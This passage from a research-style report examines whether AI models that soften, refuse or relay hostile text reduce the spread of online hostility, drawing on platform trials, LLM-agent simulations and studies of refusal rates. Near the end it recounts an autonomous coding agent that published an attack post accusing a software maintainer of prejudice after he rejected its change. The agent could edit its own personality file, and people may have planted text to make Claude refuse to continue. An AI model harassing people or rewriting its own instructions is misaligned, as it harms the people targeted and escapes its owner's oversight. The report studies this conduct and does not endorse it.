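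The trial does not directly estimate R for resharing, because participants could not reshare posts that the extension had hidden. In principle, hiding a post from someone prevents every share they would have made. The effect on participants' own writing was stronger among those who had seen more toxic content than the median before the trial. By contrast, the celebrity video had little effect on the more hateful users. Limiting what people see may therefore influence people who do not respond to appeals to goodwill.

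But participants also spent less time on the treated platforms, by 1.3 minutes a day on Facebook (9%) and 0.6 minutes on YouTube (7%), with no significant change on Twitter. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day (22%) on 38 other sites where the extension hid nothing, about as much as they lost on Facebook and YouTube together. Almost all of this went to other social media such as Reddit. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025), in *Toxic Content and Engagement*, likewise warn that regulation pushes users toward less regulated spaces. This switching differs from displacement after an assistant's refusal because the participants did not know that anything had been withheld. They seem to have found the cleaner feeds less interesting.

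Participants saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and about 6% fewer on Twitter when hostile posts were hidden, so the platforms have a financial reason not to hide such posts. A company that sells an assistant by subscription would not lose ad revenue this way, but it might lose users who found its summaries dull.

In a later trial, hiding toxic posts worsened readers' mental health. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, 2026) hid such posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from a random subset of 664 people for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression in this subset rose by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no such effect. Loneliness also increased, and the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer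 from large accounts. The paper suggests that toxic posts also show people what others around them are arguing about.

If this is right, a member of the residents' group might be better off with a summary that mentions that someone insulted the new families than with one that omits the post. The paper similarly proposes that platforms label toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them. A summary that reports the insult without repeating it would keep her informed without giving her the exact words to forward.

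### Asking people to reconsider

Twitter intervened at an earlier stage, when someone was about to post an offensive reply. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a trial in which a classifier checked replies in English before they appeared. If a reply scored as offensive, users in the treatment group saw a prompt with their text and could edit it, delete it or post it unchanged. The trial ran for six weeks in early 2021 and included 219,052 users. Twitter funded the research and employed all three authors at the time.

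Users in the treatment group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, an average of 5.80 each compared with 6.20. The total number of replies did not change significantly. After seeing a prompt, people posted the reply unchanged 69% of the time, cancelled it 9% of the time and chose to revise it 22% of the time. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were equally offensive and three were more offensive. Those that were equally offensive often had asterisks added to a swear word or no substantive changes.

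The overall effect is small partly because most offensive replies never triggered a prompt. Users in the control group wrote about 2.1 replies each that met all the conditions for a prompt, a third of the offensive replies they sent. One condition was that nobody could get more than two prompts a day. In the treatment group, about 16% of prompts led users to cancel the reply or revise it so that outside raters no longer considered it toxic. A third of 16% is a little over 5%, which accounts for most of the measured effect. The rest probably came from users who wrote fewer such replies after seeing a prompt. An assistant's effective restraint, q, is likewise lower when people use it only some of the time.

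The prompts became less effective with repetition. People cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and fewer at each later one. This was true both of people who saw only a few prompts and of those who saw five or more, and the two groups reacted similarly to the first prompt. Users would probably also tire of an assistant that asks "Are you sure?" every day. Refusals might not lose their effect with repetition, but users have other ways around them.

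The trial also measured how people outside it reacted. Of their replies to tweets that had triggered a prompt, 2.9% were offensive, compared with 3.1% for equivalent tweets in the control group. This relative fall of 5.8% is statistically significant (p = 0.02) and suggests that preventing or softening an insult prevents some insults in response. It is not clear how much of the fall came from milder wording, because people may have cancelled the worst of the prompted tweets, leaving nothing to reply to.

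In absolute terms, outsiders seem to escalate little. Even if an offensive tweet drew ten replies from them, only about 0.3 of these would be offensive on average. With an R of 0.3, a chain of insults dies out quickly, so restraint hardly shortens it. But everyone who wrote an offensive reply that qualified for a prompt became part of the trial, so these figures exclude the people most likely to hit back. Escalation among people already quarrelling could be much stronger.

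### Limits on forwarding

WhatsApp limits how many people or groups a user can forward a message to at once, whatever the message's content. By 2019 the company had lowered the limit to five. Since a group could have 256 members, a user could still reach 1,280 people by forwarding a message once.

de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the idea in a simulation based on real groups. They collected images from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections in 2018 and 2019, and used the data to build a network through which messages could spread. They were interested in false content, but a limit on forwarding treats hostile messages in the same way. They concluded that such limits can delay a message considerably but cannot stop a highly viral one from spreading through public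 groups.

The choice of model makes this conclusion likely from the start. Its users are susceptible (they haven't received the message), exposed (they have received it but not yet passed it on) or infected (they are passing it on). In the standard version, users never lose interest, so a message that keeps spreading eventually reaches everyone it can. A limit can only change how long that takes.

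Real users do lose interest. Among the images that appeared in at least two groups, about 80% circulated for no more than two days, although some still turned up two months later. When interest is short-lived, a delay also reduces the number of people reached. Suppose each share leads to 1.5 others and everybody loses interest after two days. If each round of sharing takes six hours, eight rounds fit into the two days and produce about 75 messages, counting the original. If a limit doubles the time per round, only four rounds fit, and they produce about 13 messages.

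Whether a forwarding limit also lowers R depends on what people do when they reach it. Someone who wanted to send an insult to 20 groups might stop after five, cutting her contribution to R by three quarters, or she might forward it in four batches of five, leaving her contribution unchanged. The simulation does not show which is more common. An assistant that handles forwarding can read the message, so it could send a recipe to 20 groups right away and ask for confirmation only when the message is an insult.

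### Simulated platforms

Trials like these are expensive, and many participants drop out. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), by Chhabra, De, Duskin and colleagues, 17,095 people installed a browser extension that could change their feeds, but only 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Some researchers therefore test interventions on simulated platforms whose users are language models.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built one with 500 users, each with a personality based on a respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news item, repost something or follow someone. The platform developed some familiar problems without any elaborate algorithm. Users mostly followed people from their own party, and 10% of posts received 90% of all reposts. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes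 to the platform, with five runs each:

| Version of the platform | Average reposts per post | Reposts of the most popular post |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.1 | 243 |
| Newest posts first | 1.1 | 57 |
| Less weight for popular posts | 1.2 | 121 |
| More posts from the other party | 1.1 | 181 |
| More posts that show empathy and reasoning | 1.1 | 180 |
| No repost or follower counts | 1.4 | 169 |
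| No user biographies | 1.0 | 200 |

The largest cascades shrank in all six cases, by more than three quarters when the newest posts came first, but the average cascade size hardly changed. This is largely because the simulation had the chosen user either post or repost in almost every step, so a user who passed over one post nearly always reposted another or wrote something new. A simulation of this kind can show how attention is distributed, but not whether restraint reduces total sharing.

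The changes also had side effects. Showing the newest posts first strengthened the link between extreme views and popularity. Favouring posts that show empathy and reasoning is the change most similar to an assistant that softens messages. It weakened that link and slightly increased the number of ties between the parties, but concentrated attention on fewer posts. Larooij and Törnberg did not measure hostility. They made each change more extreme than a real company would, so they regard the effects as upper limits. This is justified only if real people respond no more strongly than the simulated ones.

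In *Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations*, Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti (2026) measured toxicity in simulated conversations. They ran each conversation twice in parallel, with the same 30 users, topics and random choices, which is impossible with real people. In the second version, users who wrote something toxic received a message from a moderator and remembered it from then on. Any later difference between the two conversations should come from these messages, including differences in replies by users who had received none.

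The messages had little effect on toxicity. A standard warning changed total toxicity by −6% to +5% across five runs. Messages tailored to the user's personality reduced it by 0% to 11% when the simulated moderator could choose its tone. When the moderator was assigned a tone, either empathetic or authoritative, toxicity fell slightly in most runs but rose by 6% in one. Banning users after their second toxic post cut toxicity by about half but also removed 45% of all posts and comments. Deleting 45% of the content at random would have cut total toxicity by about 45%, so most of the apparent benefit came from having less conversation. The simulation had no reposts or follows, so it could test escalation but not the spread of a message to new people.

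### Toxicity in the wrong places

A simulation can match a real platform on average but still differ from it in the details that determine whether restraint works. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) compared 30 simulations of a technology forum on Voat, a site similar to Reddit, with 30 months of activity on the real forum. The simulations had close to the real numbers of users and opening posts, but their average toxicity was somewhat too high, at 0.143 compared with 0.119 on a scale from 0 to 1.

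But toxicity was distributed differently in the simulation than on the real forum. Simulated opening posts were nearly four times as toxic as real ones (0.116 vs. 0.031), while simulated comments were less toxic than real ones (0.161 vs. about 0.20). Given the numbers of posts and comments, an assistant that made every opening post harmless and left the comments alone would remove about 32% of all toxicity in the simulation but only 11% on the real forum. A developer who relied on the simulation would overestimate the benefit threefold and might focus on opening posts when most of the hostility is in the replies.

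The most active 1% of users also wrote a smaller share of the opening posts in the simulation, 5% compared with typically 30% on real platforms. Restraining these few people would therefore seem much less useful in the simulation than it would be in reality. Although comments were more toxic than opening posts, the simulated threads did not become more toxic as they went on, so the simulation would be poor for testing whether restraint prevents escalation.

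### Why simulated effect sizes do not carry over

The effect of restraint depends on how readily people share, which a simulation can easily get wrong. Suppose R, the average number of further shares each share leads to, is 0.8 on a real platform but 0.9 in the simulation. Preventing a tenth of shares would then reduce the mean cascade size by 47% in the simulation but only 29% on the platform. Nobody knows R for hostile content precisely enough to rule out an error of this size.

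Simulated behaviour also depends heavily on the instructions researchers give the model. When Tomašević and colleagues gave their simulated users neutral personalities in a shorter test, average toxicity fell by 47%, a larger change than any moderator's message produced in the study by Fidone and colleagues. When Huang reworded the question, simulated users refused to reshare hateful posts much less often.

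The choice of model creates a further problem for research on assistants in particular. Most commercial models are trained to be polite, so a simulated crowd based on them already contains many members that restrain hostility. Adding assistants that do the same would then seem to make little difference. Tomašević et al. and Fidone et al. avoided this by using models without the usual restrictions, but a model that will write insults may not write them when and where people would.

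A trial on real people can help check a simulation's results, but only for an intervention that both tested. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) simulated 13,835 Twitter users to test ways of getting people to engage with reliable news. Adding news posts to their feeds had an effect in the same direction as in an earlier human study, and of similar size relative to the number of posts added. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed had a far larger effect, raising the share of simulated users' actions that involved news from about 1% to 41%, but the human study had not tested this. The model read all 40 posts in a feed at once, so the result may partly reflect how language models treat the beginning of a long text rather than how people scroll.

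The simulated users also couldn't switch to other sites. In the browser-extension trial, people who saw fewer insults spent more time on other sites, and on X the ranking system may have magnified a small change in reposting. A simulation includes such effects only if its designers think of them and know how strong they are, which they have to learn from trials on real platforms.

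## What assistants do when they write, rewrite or relay hostile text

In the trials described so far, researchers chose which posts to hide, when to interrupt a user and what the warning said. An ordinary assistant's behavior depends on its training and instructions, and whoever wrote the instructions may not have considered insults. It might tone down the post about the new families, repeat it word for word or help its user make it harsher.

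How assistants handle hostile text varies greatly with the task. Language models tend to drop insults when they retell a text, though they often keep the accusation behind the insult. When they write on behalf of one person, their restraint depends on the model, the instructions and how severe the requested insult is.

### A hundred retellings

For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara built chains of 100 AI agents, each a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They told each agent to share the important parts of a post about a job change with the next one. They used a language model to judge the emotions in the texts along the way.

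Strong feelings faded more than mild ones. The most intense version, written partly in capitals, fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point scale, and the second most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50. A medium-intensity version lost less than one point. Most of the decline happened in the first ten steps.

A second experiment used five versions that expressed different emotions. After the 100th step, the model received a new instruction, to share the text with a human reader. The table gives the percentage of chains in which the judge still found the original emotion:

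| Original emotion | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | Rewritten for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 99% | 94% | 59% |
| Anxiety | 100% | 96% | 27% |
| Joy | 100% | 89% | 92% |
| Hope | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Disgust | 16% | 4% | 1% |

The disgusted version used the language of moral condemnation and contamination, so it comes closest to a post that calls people filthy. The angry version spoke of betrayal and a desire for retribution. Up to the 100th step, the model removed disgust and mostly left anger alone, which is roughly what one might want from an assistant that restrains hostility. But in 61% of chains the disgusted post ended up sounding hopeful, and its readers would not have learned that the writer condemned anything.

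The instruction to write for a human reader had a larger effect on anger than the 100 steps before it, and 37% of the angry posts sounded hopeful afterwards. This step is closer to everyday use than the long chain is, since an assistant that summarises a group chat writes for a person, usually once. However, Gemini applied it to texts it had already retold 100 times, and a fresh angry post might keep more of its anger. A single relay between agents probably changes less. If disgust disappeared at a constant rate over the first ten steps, each step removed it from about 17% of the posts that still had it.

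None of these posts attacked a group of people. The anger was presumably about a former employer, and a model may treat a slur against a nationality differently, for example by refusing to repeat it. The judge also had to choose one of the five emotions, with no option for "none", so a flat account of losing a job probably still counted as angry.

### The insult goes, the accusation stays

An older set of experiments did include toxic texts. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps, using six now-outdated models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They told the models to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it or continue it. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero.

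To measure how strongly a chain pulls different texts towards the same value, they fitted a straight line to the results:

toxicity at the end = a + s × toxicity at the start

If s is 0, every text ends up equally toxic. If s is 1 and a is 0, the chain changes nothing. The strength of the pull is 1 − s, and texts that go through one chain after another settle at a toxicity of a / (1 − s). For example, if s = 0.1 and a = 0.009, a text with a toxicity of 0.8 would leave the first chain at 0.089 and the second at 0.018, and would eventually settle at 0.01.

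The pull was stronger for toxicity than for a text's length, difficulty or positivity. It was weakest when the model only had to rephrase the text and strongest when it had to continue it. Asking an assistant to tidy up an insult may therefore reduce its hostility less than asking the assistant to carry on the conversation. Rephrasing also left the mix of positive and negative texts largely unchanged, so a message can apparently lose its rude words and remain just as negative.

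The details an assistant keeps when it summarises a text may be more damaging than those it drops. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) had an early version of ChatGPT summarise stories and then summarise its own summaries. It kept more negative details than positive ones, and slightly more details that fitted gender stereotypes than details that didn't. When a detail was ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, the summaries mostly gave the unfavourable reading. The gap was largest for threats. In reports on consumer products, the share of warnings about possible harm that survived was about 52 percentage points higher than the share of other statements.

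Earlier experiments had found the same preferences in people, so ChatGPT was no worse than a person at relaying text in this respect. Most of the change happened in the first summary.

A different way of measuring shows a milder effect. In *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, 1,068 people rated the emotions in retellings, and the emotions in ChatGPT's retellings stayed stable overall. The paper suggests the model may keep specific negative details while adding new material that balances them. An average score for tone would not show this.

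Suppose the post about the new families also says that they have been breaking into garages. A summary might drop the word "filthy" but keep the claim about break-ins, and it might leave out who made that claim. When Ghafouri and Ferrara put a news report through their chains, only 8.8 of its 26 details survived on average, and quotations, hedges and attributions were lost much more often than names and places. Yet people who read the relayed texts found them more credible than the originals. The residents could end up reading a polite, credible-sounding accusation against a whole group, with no source given. It would still demean the families, but its toxicity score would be low.

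### A calm summary can still lead to hostile replies

Polite wording may not keep the next reply polite either. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated online discussions in which the first agent to reply was either hostile or constructive. All later agents had the same neutral instructions. Depending on the discussion, they read either everything written so far or a running summary plus the message they were answering. The researchers used 200 opening posts and ran each discussion twice, changing only the first agent's instructions.

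Even after a hostile start, the summaries scored below the usual threshold for toxicity, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A typical one might report only that the discussion had become heated and that participants strongly disagreed. To find out whether such summaries still had an effect, the researchers calculated

gap = average toxicity of the next message after a hostile start − the same average after a constructive start

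and counted only moments when the summary was below the threshold. The gap was positive. Summaries that a filter would have passed as harmless still led to more toxic replies, although openly toxic replies came mainly from agents that read the full discussion. Part of the gap may also come from the individual message that agents saw alongside the summary.

The gap shrank substantially when the system removed toxic text before summarising. Filtering the finished summary could leave the gap intact, because the system had already turned the insults into a neutral description of a quarrel, which a filter would not detect.

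This complicates the earlier suggestion that a summary should mention that someone insulted the new families. The mention keeps the user informed, but if the assistant drafts her reply from that summary, the draft may be more combative. A developer could show the user a summary that mentions the insult and let the model draft from one that doesn't. People may react differently from these agents, and a calm report of a quarrel might make some people less inclined to join it.

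### Whose views the suggestions serve

An assistant that helps someone write works for one side of a conversation. Huq and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in an experiment where participants received suggested messages from OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the individual version, the model received only the user's stance and instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In the relational version, it also received the stances of the others in the group, and its instructions were to acknowledge their points, find common ground and use a cooperative tone.

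Each version ran in 20 sessions, and another 20 sessions had no assistance. Participants in groups of three or four discussed a controversial topic, such as immigration, over four three-minute rounds. After each round they could move to another group.

The researchers measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people who shared a group. A correlation of 1 means people talk only to those who agree with them, and 0 means opinion makes no difference to who talks to whom. With relational suggestions the correlation fell by 0.135, a significant improvement over the sessions without assistance. With individual suggestions it did not change significantly. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, the difference between the two kinds of suggestion was also significant. The groups' average opinions drifted apart without assistance, and drifted faster with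 individual suggestions. Only 6% of participants changed their stance, so most of the effect came from changes in who talked to whom.

Messages in sessions with individual suggestions were slightly more positive than messages without assistance, though the relational suggestions had a much larger effect on tone and also lowered toxicity. The individual suggestions mainly increased the number of messages. The published figures imply that the average participant sent about 19 messages without assistance and about 26 with individual suggestions, and that the model wrote about 12 of those 26. When people adopted a suggestion, they sent it unchanged 96% of the time.

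An assistant that helps a user write more hostile messages adds to the spread of hostile content. Suppose that each hostile message leads to an average of 0.8 further shares (R = 0.8), and that assistants raise the number of hostile shares by 10%. R then rises to 0.88, and the mean cascade grows from 5 messages to 8.3. Preventing 10% of shares instead would reduce the mean only to 3.6. A few assistants that encourage hostility could therefore cancel out the effect of a larger number that restrain it.

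An assistant that serves only its user has little reason to hold back. The insulted families aren't part of the conversation and can't rate the answer or cancel a subscription. Training may also discourage restraint. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) note in *Beyond Inefficiency* that the common method of training models on human feedback optimises them for user approval. A user who wants a devastating reply will approve of one. Restraint then has to come from a developer's rule or from instructions that take other people into account, like those given to the relational version.

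Giving people the same advice directly had less effect. In 20 later sessions, Huq and colleagues displayed the relational advice on the screen without offering suggestions, and segregation did not detectably change. These sessions took place the following year with different participants, so this comparison is weaker than the others. But the result is consistent with the modest effect of Twitter's prompts, which also left the rewriting to the user.

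The experiment is limited evidence about hostile content because the participants were paid strangers who spent half an hour together, and few of them probably had a reason to hurt anyone. The individual version also had explicit instructions to be firm and not to seek compromise. An assistant without such instructions might fall somewhere between the two versions.

### When someone asks for an insult

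In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations from several chatbot platforms, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2% of the chatbots' messages as toxic. The rates for two similar collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, were 4.12% and 5.18%. On every platform the researchers measured, chatbots gave more toxic replies in conversations where the user's messages were more toxic.

These percentages are a poor measure of how often chatbots comply. The rate would be 3.2% if 4% of messages asked for toxic text and chatbots supplied it 80% of the time, but also if 32% of messages asked for it and chatbots supplied it 10% of the time. The moderation tool also flags sexual and violent content as well as harassment, and it may flag a reply that quotes an insult only to explain why it is offensive.

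Simulated debates allow a more direct comparison of models. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold had pairs of agents argue about controversial topics, and sometimes they told one agent to be mildly, moderately or heavily toxic. They compared three models that anyone can download. The results for Meta's Llama 3.1 came from an earlier study by Mangold.

| Model | Debates without toxicity | Mild | Moderate | Heavy |
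|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 232 | 228 | 231 | almost none |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 998 | 1,000 | 999 | 989 |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Llama refused to write most of the heavily toxic debates, but it wrote mildly and moderately toxic ones about as readily as civil ones. The other two models almost never refused. A user whose assistant runs on Llama could therefore get around its refusals by switching to another model or asking for a slightly milder insult.

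If other assistants also refuse only the worst requests, their effect on the total number of hostile messages is limited. If heavily toxic messages made up a tenth of that total, assistants that refused all of these and nothing else would prevent at most 10% of hostile messages, even if everybody used an assistant for every message. A model might be stricter about a message to a real neighbour than about a simulated debate, because the message could hurt someone. But it might also be less strict, because a request to "make this complaint firmer" doesn't mention toxicity.

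Developers' rules also leave gaps. OpenAI's early-2025 rule against hateful content directed at protected groups covers the post about families from one country, but not an insult to one neighbour over a parking space, which is allowed unless another rule forbids it. The heavily toxic debates from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's own model, may not have broken the rule either, since a debater can abuse an opponent without mentioning any group.

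Personalisation may weaken restraint further. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models imitated social media users. Without examples of a user's writing, every model wrote only a small proportion of toxic replies. Toxicity emerged when the prompt included the user's own comments. Imitation was the purpose of the simulation, but an assistant that learns its user's style from old messages works in much the same way. Its restraint might then fail for the users who are hostile most often. Among the Nigerian users of X, for example, restraining everyone except the most hateful quarter would prevent at most 28% of hateful posts.

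The wording of a request matters too, as it did for Huang's simulated users, so a model's measured refusal rate applies only to the wording tested.

### Agents that post for themselves

On Chirper, a social network whose users are all language models, each agent usually starts with a short description of its personality, then posts, replies and follows others without anyone requesting the individual posts. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), an early study of the site, found that over 97% of the content was not toxic and that a small proportion of accounts produced a considerable amount of the toxic content.

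*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers far more data, with 7 million posts by 32,000 agents between April 2023 and May 2024. Of these agents, 31% wrote at least one toxic post. Even a low rate of toxic posts could produce that share, because the agents wrote about 219 posts each on average. If every agent had written that many and toxic posts had occurred at random, one toxic post in 590 would have been enough.

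In this larger collection, most toxic posts came from the many moderately toxic agents rather than a few extreme ones, so switching off the worst accounts would achieve less than changing the models or their instructions. Hashemi and Macy tested a change in instructions on 500 agents that had posted toxic content before. They asked the agents whether they would share the same post again, and gave half of them an additional prompt to consider the harm it might do. These agents were 43% less willing to share it.

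The test measured the agents' answers about what they would do, not what they later posted. If the effect is real, it could last longer than the effect of reminders on people. Twitter users responded less to each further prompt, but a model can receive the same instruction before every post, unless whoever runs the agent deletes it.

For 80% of toxic agents on Chirper, toxic posts received slightly less engagement than their other posts, but for the remaining 20% they received far more. Toxic agents also followed each other less than toxic people do. When accounts were classified by whether they had ever posted something toxic, the correlation between linked accounts was 0.064 on Chirper and between 0.125 and 0.15 in two human networks. Because toxic agents are more dispersed, complex contagion should have more difficulty starting among them, but their toxic posts probably reach more non-toxic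 agents.

Hostility also makes exchanges between agents longer. The debates that Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold simulated ended when the two sides agreed. Moderate toxicity lengthened Llama's debates by 25% on average, from 9.5 messages to 11.8. Heavy toxicity lengthened GPT-OSS's debates by 74% and Mistral's by 143%, from 8.3 messages to 20.1. The toxic agent won more often than its opponent, so an owner who only wants an agent to win arguments would have a reason to allow insults, and everyone else in the discussion would have more of them to read. The percentages probably don't apply to people, because people can leave and haven't had the same training to be agreeable.

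### An agent's attack on a programmer

The owner of an AI agent called MJ Rathbun set it up with OpenClaw, a program for running autonomous agents, to find and fix errors in scientific software. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, rejected a change the agent had submitted. In February 2026, the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written attacking Shambaugh and accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*).

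According to Shambaugh's post on his blog, The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The owner's messages to the agent were typically five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

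Nobody seems to have used a trick to get around the model's safety training. A file in plain English defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. It also included an instruction not to be "an asshole", so a general instruction to behave decently was not enough. The agent could edit this file, and the owner did not know when some of the lines had appeared. The owner also switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing.

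Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that its owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His main evidence for autonomy is the agent's record on the software platform GitHub. The Shamblog reports that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the roughly 1,100-word attack eight hours in. But the record doesn't show what the owner told the agent during those hours.

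The agent published the attack once, and people then spread the story widely, many of them presumably to warn others or to defend Shambaugh. Assistants that declined to pass the story on would also have suppressed his side of it. Restraint would have worked best before publication. For instance, the software could have required the owner to approve each post, though that would have helped only if the owner had read the post and objected.

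Other AI tools then made things worse for Shambaugh. The news site Ars Technica retracted an article about the attack because it contained quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. When he asked chatbots to research what had happened, their safety filters often ended the conversation, although no filter had stopped the agent from publishing the attack. Two readers of his blog suspected that the conversations ended because people had filled the agent's pages with text that makes Anthropic's Claude refuse to continue.

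It is unclear how common such attacks are. Matias (2026), who studies online communities, was still asking on Mastodon in November whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment. He expects both deliberate and unintended cases to become more common.

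## How much communication assistants reach, and how users avoid a refusal

How much an assistant slows the spread of hostile content depends on the model, on how many hostile messages people ask it to help with, and on what they do after a refusal. Even an assistant that declines every insult prevents none if people write their insults without it or type them by hand after it declines.

### Effective restraint

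Effective restraint, q, is the share of would-be hostile messages that assistants in fact prevent. It is the product of four shares:

q = reach × recognition × withholding × no displacement

Reach is the share of hostile messages that pass through an assistant. Recognition is the share of these messages that the assistant identifies as hostile. Withholding is the share of identified messages that it declines to handle or softens until they are no longer hostile. The last factor is the share of withheld messages that users don't send another way.

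Suppose people are about to send 1,000 hostile messages. A quarter of them (250) pass through an assistant, which recognises 80% of these (200) and withholds half of those (100). Users send 30 of the withheld messages some other way, so 70 remain unsent:

0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 7%

According to the formula for cascade size, a q of 7% reduces the mean cascade from 10 messages to 6.1 when R is 0.9, but only from 1.43 to 1.39 when R is 0.3. The four percentages are invented to show how the factors combine.

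Since no factor can exceed 1, q can't be larger than the smallest factor. In the example, perfect recognition would raise q only to 8.75%, while doubling the reach would raise it to 14%. If only 2% of hostile messages passed through an assistant, q would be below 2% even if the assistant declined 90% of hostile requests and users rarely tried again.

How often an assistant recognises and withholds hostile content depends mostly on the model. If an assistant recognised only a third of hostile messages, about the share of offensive replies that Twitter's prompts covered, q in the example would fall to 2.9%.

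How often a model refuses can change with every release. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed public logs of conversations with 15 language models. Of the opening requests that a moderation tool scored in the riskiest tenth, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 refused 11%, the November 2023 version 42% and the January 2024 version 26%. These requests included sexual and violent ones as well as insults. Refusals may be rarer when a user only wants a text improved. Tsirtsis and colleagues had nine models draft and improve posts on contested topics, and the models refused in only a few cases, because of offensive content.

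### How many messages assistants write

The most direct evidence on reach comes from software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026) covers about a million posts and replies from five platforms. The figures come from Pangram, which sells such software and so benefits from concern about AI-written text. The sample is what users of Pangram's browser extension saw, limited to those who agreed to share their data. People who install a tool for spotting AI text probably don't have typical feeds.

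| Kind of text | Share written entirely by AI |
|---|---|
| All items | 13.8% |
| Items over 250 words | 25.7% |
| Long posts on LinkedIn | over 40% |
| X | 10.0% |
| Reddit, opening posts | 11.6% |
| Reddit, replies | at most 1.9% |

LinkedIn accounted for a third of the items but 62% of the AI-written ones, which implies that on average about 8% of items on the other four platforms were AI-written. Opening posts were more often AI-written than replies. This remained true on Reddit after Pangram accounted for length, with opening posts 5.25 times as likely as replies to be AI-written. But on LinkedIn, comments were slightly more likely to be AI-written than posts of similar length.

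People quarrel mostly in replies. If hostile replies on Reddit are AI-written no more often than other replies, assistants that refused to write any would reduce their number by less than 2%. Pangram scanned only texts of more than 50 words, which would have excluded the post about the "filthy" families. Longer texts were more often AI-written on four of the five platforms, so the true share of AI-written replies may be even lower.

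Other gaps in the data make assistants' reach look smaller than it is. A detector may miss a post that an assistant only proofread, and it can't count a message that the user abandoned after an assistant refused to write it. It also can't measure how many people read a summary of a discussion instead of the discussion itself. The data also leave out private messages, where assistants are probably more common.

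Older data from Reddit also suggest that assistants are least common where people argue. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined comments from 51 Reddit communities between 2022 and 2024. The monthly share of AI-written comments peaked at 8.46% in a community for teenagers but never exceeded 1.28% in the politics community. Discussion communities had the lowest shares, which La Cava and colleagues attribute to people wanting to express their own views there. They counted only long comments that their detector was almost certain were AI-written, so the true shares were probably higher. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024.

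### Having an assistant and using it

Many platforms now provide their own assistant. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found AI tools on 17 of 40 social platforms, including writing assistants on Facebook and Meta's other platforms. But people often don't use these tools, or use them for something other than writing.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 680 Americans talked in groups of five on a discussion site built for the study. Their topics were cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and a universal basic income. Some groups had a chatbot beside the discussion, and 94.4% of their members tried it at least once. But only 13–16% of the comments they posted shared text with the chatbot's answers. They asked for help writing a response in 13% of their requests and for a fact check in 24%.

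Even when almost everyone used an assistant, its words appeared in only about one comment in seven. It could have influenced what people thought when they wrote the other six, but it could not withhold any of the text. Tools that start from the user's own draft reach more of the text. Another version of the site offered feedback on drafts, and between 50% and 58% of participants used it in each discussion. But in the conversation about cats and dogs, 42% of drafts did not change after the feedback.

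### Reposts and automatic posting

Reposts, which need no assistant, made up about 79% of hateful messages among the Nigerian users of X (3.1 of every 3.9). If assistants handle no reposts, they can reach at most about 21% of these messages, even if people use one for everything they write themselves.

The lack of reposts also reduces what restraint can achieve. The formula for cascade size assumes that assistants prevent reshares. If they prevent 7% of original posts instead, there are 7% fewer cascades, but the rest are as large as before. At R = 0.9, the total number of hostile messages then falls by 7%, compared with 39% if assistants prevent 7% of reshares. The formula fits chains of written replies better, because an assistant could be involved at every step.

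This would change if assistants routinely forwarded and posted for their users, but there is little evidence on how often they do. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that LinkedIn blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts every day. That figure excludes automated comments that got through, and most of the blocked attempts probably came from spam software, not from assistants replying for a user. The blocking does show that some platforms resist automatic posting. As long as they succeed, most public reposts will remain outside an assistant's reach.

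### Who uses assistants, and which ones

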